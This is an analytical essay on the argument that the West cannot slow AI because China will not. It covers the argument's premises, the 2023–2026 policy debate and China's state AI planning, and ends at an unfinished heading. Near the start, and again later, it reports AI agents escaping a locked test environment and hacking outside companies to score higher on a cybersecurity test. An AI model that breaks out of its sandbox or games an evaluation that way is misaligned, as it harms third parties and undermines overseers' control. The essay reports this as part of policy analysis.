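# China's AI strategy and the argument against slowing down AI

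## The argument that the West cannot slow AI because China will not

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development. "We can't pause," he said at a public event. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It is a short form of what can be called the China argument, the claim that Western countries should not slow AI development because China would carry on and take the lead.

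The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In practice, "the West" mostly means the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based. Other Western governments can regulate the AI their citizens use, but they have few frontier developers to slow down.

People who want to slow AI fear that models will soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand them. They most want to avoid loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A small early example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows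 for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The five premises

Bessent's remark leaves most of the reasoning to the listener. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. China is pursuing the same advanced AI as the West and will not stop of its own accord.
2. The Chinese government places little restraint on its developers.
3. China is close enough to take the lead if the West slows.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of not slowing.
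5. No agreement could make both sides slow.

**Conclusion:** the West should not slow AI development.

Someone who opposes a slowdown because of China needs every claim on the list to be true, though other reasons to oppose one, such as the cures and economic growth it might delay, don't depend on these claims.

Premise 1 is about China's aims. Many Western developers say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country can spend heavily on AI without pursuing either. It may care more about diffusion, the spread of AI into use across industry, services and government. A government that mainly wanted better factories and hospitals would have less reason to rush to take advantage of a Western slowdown. The words "of its own accord" in the premise also matter.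 If Chinese leaders would stop at some point out of fear for their own safety, the West could stop there too without losing anything.

(One of these words now needs care. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The industry still mostly uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. So when Bessent announced a US-Chinese dialogue on "super intelligence" in November, the subject was AI in general.)

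The China argument needs premise 2 because a country can pursue AGI and still restrain its developers. If China wants AGI but makes its developers test, register and sometimes withhold their models, Western governments could impose similar burdens and keep the same relative position. The argument therefore depends on Chinese regulation being light-touch, meaning that it leaves developers largely free because it imposes few binding duties or is weakly enforced.

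Premise 3 concerns the gap between the two countries. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, are partly meant to keep that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to those chips and tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If the gap is wide, or if controls can keep it from closing, the West could slow down for a while without losing its lead.

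How Chinese developers keep up matters as much as how far behind they are. One method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The undated essay *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, notes that people who want a treaty with China assume that China would otherwise overtake the United States, yet some of them also say that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If copying explains most of that progress, slowing American progress would also slow China's, even without a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation and calls for a measurement, which nobody yet has, of how much a given Chinese release depends on the public capabilities of US models. But it shows that being only a few months behind does not mean China could take the lead, as premise 3 requires.

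With premise 4 the argument turns from prediction to a comparison of harms. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Trump put the stakes more starkly in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", a line that appears in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. It is not enough, though, for a Chinese lead to be bad. It has to be bad enough, and likely enough, to outweigh whatever safety the West would gain by slowing. In symbols, slowing alone is a mistake only if

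q × L > s × D

where q is the increase in the probability of a Chinese lead if the West slows, L is how bad that lead would be, s is the reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe that slowing would buy, and D is how bad the catastrophe would be.

In an invented example, slowing raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 30 percentage points and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5, and a Chinese lead is one fifth as bad as a catastrophe. Counting one catastrophe as 1, the expected loss from slowing is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the expected gain is 0.05, so the argument against slowing narrowly holds. If the West's lead over China turns out to be wider than expected, and slowing therefore raises the chance of a Chinese lead by only 15 points, the loss falls to 0.03. Slowing is then the better choice, even though a Chinese lead is considered just as bad as before.

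The terms also affect one another. A catastrophe could start in a Chinese laboratory as well as an American one, so if Chinese developers would keep working toward the same systems with little care, a Western slowdown removes only part of the danger, and s shrinks. This strengthens the China argument. It also means that Chinese aims and regulation affect both the chance of losing the lead and the safety gained by slowing.

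Premise 5 rules out the remaining alternative, an agreement. Its defenders usually point to the difficulty of verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. A government that cannot detect cheating has reason to expect it, and therefore to cheat first. The premise is a strong claim because it must rule out informal understandings and limited deals as well as a full treaty.

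### "Do not slow alone" and "do not slow at all"

Without premise 5, the other four support only the weaker conclusion that the West should not slow AI *alone*. Someone who accepts that conclusion could still strongly want a slowdown and spend years pursuing one through diplomacy.

People on both sides of the debate accept the weaker conclusion. In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 of them had signed it by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, concedes that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories infer that the US government should support an international effort to build the tools for slowing together. Bessent starts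 from much the same pressure but infers that the US cannot pause. He and the signatories disagree mostly about premise 5.

This step is easy to miss in the remark of 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause" can mean either that China will not pause if America simply goes first (premise 1) or that it will not pause under any arrangement (premise 5). The Center for American Progress noticed the ambiguity. It read Bessent's dismissal as assuming that China would not cooperate internationally on governing AI, so that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation, though on the pessimistic view it might not. A reader who accepts only the first meaning cannot validly draw a conclusion that depends on the second.

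Opponents of the argument also leave a gap if they refute only premise 5, because that shows a joint slowdown is possible but doesn't support slowing down alone. To defend slowing down alone, they have to refute one of the first four premises.

### What "slowing" can mean

Bessent was talking about a pause. Many of the proposals made in 2026 are for other measures, and the China argument applies to some of them more than others.

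A pause is a halt to the training of more capable models. The best-known request for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The pause was to last six months, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. A later letter from the institute, which gathered over 50,000 signatures according to the AI Safety Newsletter, sought a moratorium on superintelligence only. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The China argument is strongest against a national pause, because China would continue developing AI while the leading country stopped.

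Pacing means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, without halting work, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines it this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The July letter is milder still, calling only for the ability to brake if necessary and not for a stop or pause, as The Decoder pointed out. An opponent can still object that pacing gives up some of the lead, but it gives up less than a halt would, and the amount can be adjusted. If Chinese developers advance as fast as Western ones had been advancing, a six-month halt gives up six months of the lead, while slowing by a quarter over the same period gives up about six weeks.

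Ordinary regulation need not slow frontier AI development. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. An audit takes money and staff time, but whether it reduces the lead over China depends on the particular audit, and a general argument against pausing cannot settle that. American politicians have nonetheless applied that argument to regulation. In May 2026 Trump abandoned the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). The version he issued on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), set up a voluntary programme for giving the government early access to new models, but it still attributes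 American leadership partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation".

Rules can also delay a model's release without restricting its training. The US government did this in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which were applied to models instead of chips, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company in that position can keep improving its models internally, so delaying customers' access does not directly reduce the models' capability.

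A coordinated slowdown is a pause or pacing that the United States and China undertake together. Premises 1 to 4 barely apply to it, since a rival that slows at the same rate gains no ground. Any objection has to rest on premise 5 or on doubt that a particular deal would hold. Talks alone are not a slowdown. The dialogue that Bessent described in November covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

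### Who "China" is

The premises speak of China as if one person were deciding. Several bodies share the work, and they want somewhat different things.

General secretary Xi Jinping and the Politburo, which includes a smaller Standing Committee, lead the Chinese Communist Party. The Party sets the direction, and the government carries it out. The State Council, the government's cabinet, supervises the ministries and issues the national plans for AI.

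The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the body AI companies deal with most often when they launch a product. It writes many of the rules on AI services and registers chatbots before they reach the public. It also serves as the office of a Party commission, so it is concerned with political content as well as technical safety. Promoting the industry is mostly left to other bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and many technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments such as data centres. Provinces and cities also use their own money to subsidise compute and back start-ups, which they compete to attract.

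The models come from companies, most of them private. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet firms that build AI alongside their older businesses. Huawei makes models and also chips meant to replace the American ones China cannot freely buy. Among the smaller developers, Western readers are most likely to have heard of DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, which released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Other small developers include Zhipu and MiniMax.

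## Who makes the argument and what policies it supports

In the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, the China argument became a standard reply in Western politics to calls to slow AI. Politicians, officials and companies have since used it to support a wide range of policies, including a government-funded race to AGI and looser copyright rules. A few people who use the argument also want to slow AI at some point.

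### Replies to the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out on 29 March 2023 and called for a public and verifiable pause. On 6 April Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released systems without knowing what they were doing. He still wanted the industry to write its own voluntary rules, for a reason unrelated to China. He expected any government response to be "clumsy" because so few people in government understood the technology.

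Two senior Pentagon officials argued against slowing down AI at a conference in Baltimore on 3 May. John Sherman, the chief information officer, warned that "potential adversaries overseas" would not stop if America did. Craig Martell, the chief digital and AI officer, said that the country would have lost its leadership after six months without development, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Martell was still "scared to death" of generative AI, because he worried that people would trust it too much, not that machines would escape human control. He asked the audience for tools to detect when someone was using AI to sway people.

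The argument had reached the Senate by then. At a hearing in April, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, called a pause the greater risk, TechTarget reported. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, told Rounds that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate. Matheny preferred to delay China's access to advanced chips through the export controls of October 2022, Defense Daily reported. The exchange already included premise 5, the claim that no agreement could work, and export controls, a policy that many later speakers would attach to it.

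The institute had answered the objection before most of these people raised it. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. What Martell said a month later contradicts the first argument. He and the institute disagreed about how long a rival would need to catch up, which is measurable, but neither gave an estimate.

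Some Chinese professionals signed the letter too, according to *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a survey of attitudes to it among Chinese academics, industry and the public.

### 2024: from refusing a pause to winning a race

Schmidt and Sherman had argued only against stopping. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, extended the argument into a case for national mobilisation in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought AGI could arrive as early as 2027 and superintelligence soon after. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would give a country total military dominance, including the ability to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, and that the United States "must win".

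Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to "wake up" to AGI as the technology advanced, though he did not claim that China was already racing. He thought they could then catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than America, and by stealing the algorithms or the finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. To prevent such theft, he wanted those laboratories locked down.

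Aschenbrenner's reasoning about safety is more unusual. He thought the United States might have to delay by, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems. If its rival kept up its own pace, that delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. He wanted a big lead partly so that America could "cash in" some of it for safety.

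Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean staying behind for good, so each would be tempted to cheat. This version of premise 5 applies best to the situation he described, a close race late in development, and less well to agreements that governments might make earlier.

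In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it its top annual recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). The name refers to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have money and multiyear contracting powers for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the AI industry a "DX" rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of others. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission did not propose a specific investment strategy.

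Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Commission's report, nearly 800 pages long, contains no evidence for this and mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommend the American programme. The Commission had shown that China wanted to lead in AI, which is a weaker claim. Its next list, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), opens instead with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions, and proposes a single agency to deal with it.

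### 2025: from a pause to ordinary law

By 2025 few people in Washington were proposing a pause, and supporters of the China argument turned it against ordinary legislation. The fullest example comes from OpenAI. On 13 March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent the White House a set of proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that was narrowing. Nearly every request in the document draws on that rivalry:

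| What OpenAI asked for | How China enters the case |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws, with liability protection for companies that join a voluntary federal programme | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| A right to train on copyrighted material | Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says |
| Strict chip controls on China, and looser terms for friendly countries | China will otherwise spread its own AI abroad |
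| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres and power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Faster government purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in administration, security and the military |

None of these requests is about a pause. State laws do create a real asymmetry, since a state cannot easily fine a developer in Hangzhou. Lehane counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year, but that number does not show how much any of them would delay a developer. On copyright he went further and wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

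OpenAI's proposals overlapped with those of other organizations. Just Security compared submissions from AI developers, think tanks and business groups and found that they shared several themes, including energy and infrastructure, overriding state laws, and export controls.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration's official summary sets out three lines of work: removing "red tape", building data centres and power supply, and spreading American AI abroad while tightening chip controls. Although the plan describes AI as a race, it also includes safety work, such as research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable. The plan also calls for federal agencies to keep AI funding away from states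 with "burdensome" AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025).

That clause revived an idea that Congress had just rejected. In June Senator Ted Cruz had backed a provision in the budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, said in a press release titled *ICYMI* that the measure would help America "beat China in the AI race" by sparing developers conflicting state rules. Cruz told fellow Republicans that a vote to remove it would be "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

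Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that states had to protect people, including her state's musicians and artists, because Congress had failed to do so. Warning about China doesn't answer that objection. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress, by signing an order aimed at pre-empting state AI regulation (Arroyo 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2025), begins with American leadership and "dominance across many domains" and accuses the previous president of trying to "paralyze this industry". A president has limited power to override state law, and Lehane had himself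 conceded in a footnote to his submission that doing so would take an act of Congress.

### September 2026

The argument was again used against its original target after Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the weekend of 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Trump replied with a burst of social media posts, including the line about whoever wins AI. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On 15 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times repeated the remark, citing Reuters, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

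Johnson was repeating Schmidt's position of April 2023, that there should be no pause and that the industry should write its own rules. Amodei had acknowledged the worry behind it in a television interview two days earlier, when he called the chance that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

On 29 September Trump put self-regulation into a document. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where the term again means AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it provides for four layers of control over frontier models:

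- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the companies' acceptance of responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

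While Altman was giving a speech to launch new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's outside auditors and board committees are meant to catch that kind of failure, but the accord gives no regulator the power to step in if a company ignores them.

### Four policies drawn from one rivalry

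The people who make this argument all fear losing to China, but that fear leads them to support at least four different policies: regulating less, building faster, tightening export controls, and slowing down only as much as the lead over China allows.

**Regulating less** has had the most political support. Cruz, Trump and Johnson all favour it, as OpenAI did in its 2025 submission. Rules differ in whether they reduce America's lead, but Cruz's provision would have covered state AI laws in general.

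The Commission, the White House and OpenAI all want America to build faster. The argument against slowing down isn't enough to support this, because even if America would lose its lead by slowing down, its present speed may be enough to keep it. Someone could therefore oppose both a pause and a Manhattan Project. Speeding up makes a Chinese lead less likely but may also increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Commission's recommendation deals only with the race and does not mention the danger of losing control of what the programme builds.

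Supporters of **tighter export controls** want to slow China instead. Matheny argued for this in 2023, and both the Commission and the White House include it among their proposals. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025) combined it with a call for active development at home. Matthew Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Export controls are the only policy here that is easy to reconcile with a slowdown, because if they work, they lengthen America's lead and give it more room to slow down without falling behind.

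The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is a critical history of how this policy arose. According to the essay, AI safety researchers first proposed restricting compute to prevent misuse by anyone. Attention in Washington then narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022, and the first sweeping controls followed in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this change was a mistake that has blocked international work on safety and could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. If export controls have blocked that work, they help to make premise 5 true, because they widen the lead but make an agreement harder to reach.

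Aschenbrenner and Amodei would **slow down as far as the lead allows**. They accept much of the China argument but reject its conclusion, because they think a country far enough ahead can accept some delay. They disagree about diplomacy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) summarises Amodei's plan as outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, common commitments by developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would protect the lead while American companies slow down.

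Leavy objects that this plan would damage America in two contests, the race to superintelligence and the competition to supply the open-weight models on which everyone else builds. Release tests and an owner who can recall a faulty model are hard to combine with models that anyone can download and alter. Leavy points out that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. That is good evidence that Chinese models are popular, but the China argument is mainly about who would reach superintelligence first, and download counts are weak evidence about that.

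### The charge of self-interest

Critics often suspect that companies talk about China out of commercial self-interest. Each request in OpenAI's 2025 submission would lower the company's costs, reduce its legal risk or bring it customers, so this criticism is easy to make. OpenAI had earlier called for regulation. The headline of Meyer (2025), *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, links the rivalry to the company's legal wishes.

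After the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by Meta, said that China would be "the one that benefits", according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis when he published it.

People who want to slow down face the same suspicion. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said he "80%" suspected Musk of backing the pause letter to catch up. Musk was then working on a rival to ChatGPT. Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are sincere but thinks the proposals in the pacing plan all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent,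 because they would depend on the company's backers if those backers paid them well, and would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if they were paid badly. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, said that American companies are finding it harder to stay ahead and want everyone else to slow down while they keep going.

Amodei's record shows why critics are wary. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, according to the Cairo Review essay, he had become a staunch proponent of winning one. A commercial motive would explain the change, but so would eight years of progress in AI and a darker view of the Chinese government. The essay can't establish which explanation is right, and outsiders probably couldn't either.

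There is fairly good evidence that the argument often serves the interests of the people who make it, but that doesn't make it wrong. A company that profits from weak regulation may still be right that a particular law would help its Chinese rivals, just as a company with a lead may be right that everyone should slow down. Several of the people who made the China argument in 2023, including Sherman, Martell and Matheny, had no AI model to sell. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both have money at stake, so their motives can't show which side is right.

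It should change how much evidence a listener asks for, especially when a claim rests mainly on the speaker's word. To judge Lehane's warning about copyright, for example, an outsider would need to know how much worse American models would be if developers had to pay for the protected works they train on, and how much of that loss more spending could make up. Lehane gave no estimate of either.

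## How the Chinese state directs AI development

In July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Long afterward, OpenAI used the same date in its warning that China meant to overtake America. On its own, the plan seems to describe a single national project.

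How much the Chinese government directs AI development matters to the argument against slowing down. If it directs every laboratory, it could keep them all working through a Western pause or order them all to stop. It has less control over either outcome if it mostly subsidises companies that are already building AI.

### What makes AI "strategic"

The State Council called AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In Chinese policy, a strategic technology gets public money and a place in the top national plans, with dated targets that ministries and provinces must turn into their own programmes. The government also wants to make the technology at home so that no other country can cut off the supply. The 2017 planners admitted that China lacked major original work in core algorithms and high-end chips. This was five years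 before the first sweeping American export controls, so the controls made the existing goal of self-reliance more urgent.

The plan set goals for three dates:

| Year | Standing China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
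| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is three times China's target for 2025 and already above its target for 2030. The figure warrants some caution because Xinhua is the state news agency and officials can easily change which industries count as "core". It also measures only the size of the sector, which could grow a lot from smart cameras and customer-service chatbots without producing any frontier models.

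In 2017, China's planners didn't foresee where the AI frontier would be. Their plan listed language understanding alongside swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and many other research topics. The plan was clearer about who should choose the technical route. Under "market-dominant", one of its four basic principles, companies would choose, while the government supplied guidance, money and rules.

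### From building an industry to spreading it

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions ("opinions" is a common name for a document that tells ministries and provinces what to work on). The emphasis had moved to spreading the use of AI across science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wanted the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets appear in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

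It is unclear what these are percentages of. The council counts connected cars, AI-equipped phones, household robots and wearables among the devices, so people replacing their phones could account for much of the progress. Models well behind the frontier would be good enough for most of these uses, so a halt to frontier training in America would make little difference to a provincial official trying to reach 70%.

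The opinions also cover research. The council asked for new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and listed these under "basic support capabilities", after the six fields of application.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, the main statement of China's national priorities for 2026 to 2030, covers both AI research and its applications. According to CSET, the Party's Central Committee approved a list of priorities in October 2025, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, then developed it into a detailed outline. The congress passed the outline in March 2026, promising "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

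The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, made this count in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, where he also noted the plan's close resemblance to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. Both governments describe AI as a contest between powers, want to speed up its development and favour open-source models. They differ most over the role of the state, because Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles while Beijing wants to organise the supply of chips, computing and data itself.

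The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and nuclear fusion. The planners want high-performance AI chips, the basic software to run them, and research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. AI Plus has its own chapter. A single phrase about exploring "pathways towards general AI" has drawn much attention from people asking whether China is pursuing AGI.

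The plan's numerical targets are more modest than its language. It calls for research and development spending across the economy to grow by more than 7% a year. Growth of 7% would compound to about 40% over five years, but it is slower than the 9.1% recorded for 2025. The plan also calls for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5%. Chinese planners classify both targets as "anticipatory" rather than "binding". The binding targets cover areas such as carbon emissions, grain capacity and forest cover. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators is specifically about AI.

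### How a plan becomes chips, loans and data centres

A national plan in China mostly consists of instructions to other officials. Ministries act on it first, by writing narrower plans for their own sectors. Five months after the 2017 plan, the industry ministry produced a three-year action plan with concrete measures of progress, which DigiChina's *Translation* reproduces. Ministries have also written sector plans for AI Plus, which the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates. The plan for factories, CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for others to copy. The commission and the energy administration wrote another for the power and fuel industries.

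The State Council told provinces and cities to adapt AI Plus to local conditions. They have strong reasons to be seen doing so, since a successful AI company brings tax revenue and prestige. Besides subsidies, they can offer companies public contracts and permission to experiment. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in DigiChina's forum that robotaxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities and had been allowed to operate commercially in only six American ones, although American companies had started testing years earlier. She attributes China's wider rollout to local pilot zones, where officials write liability and insurance rules during the trials.

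**Money** reaches companies more through investment funds and banks than through grants. A state fund typically combines capital from the central government, state banks and local authorities, and buys shares in companies that private investors may also back. The biggest one relevant to AI is the third national chip fund, which China set up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion. A separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Banks lend far more. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the forum, reported that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms of all kinds had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Companies have to repay these loans, so the subsidy is only what they save from easier terms.

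The Chinese and American governments have spent on roughly the same scale, at least on chips. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise factories. This comparison leaves out earlier Chinese funds, Chinese local subsidies and American tax credits.

The Chinese state is a major investor in chips, but the money behind Chinese AI models is largely private, and there is much less of it than in America. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The index mostly captures outside investment in companies, so it misses what large firms spend on themselves, but that spending was also lopsided. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. The next month Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years for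 cloud and AI infrastructure, or about $17 billion a year. Alibaba's total was still more than six times the size of the Chinese state's AI fund.

In the short run, direct government action can achieve the most in **computing power**. Under a programme called East-West Compute Transfer, China builds data centres in its western regions, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded coast. The new Five-Year Plan adds government purchases of computing services, leasing schemes and lower prices for small firms. It also proposes national monitoring and scheduling, so that a job waiting in one city can run on idle machines in another.

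Electricity is plentiful by comparison. China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University who also wrote for the forum. Wallace was disappointed with the plan because clean power has been covering the growth in demand without replacing much coal. But growth in supply matters more to a company that wants to build a data centre.

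The state also encourages demand for **domestic chips**. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reported in the forum that energy subsidies had cut power costs by up to half at some data centres using Chinese AI processors. That makes a less efficient chip affordable to run. The finance ministry had also proposed that officials discount the price of domestic products by 20% when comparing bids for public contracts. Under such a rule, a Chinese bid of 120 million yuan would be treated as 96 million and beat a foreign bid of 100 million, but taxpayers would still pay the full 120 million.

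Companies have reacted quickly. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, Sun wrote, and Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. Anyone who wants large public contracts now more or less has to work with Chinese hardware. Sun worries that the subsidies are bets on particular technologies, and it is unclear what happens if those bets fail.

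### Why open-weight models suit the strategy

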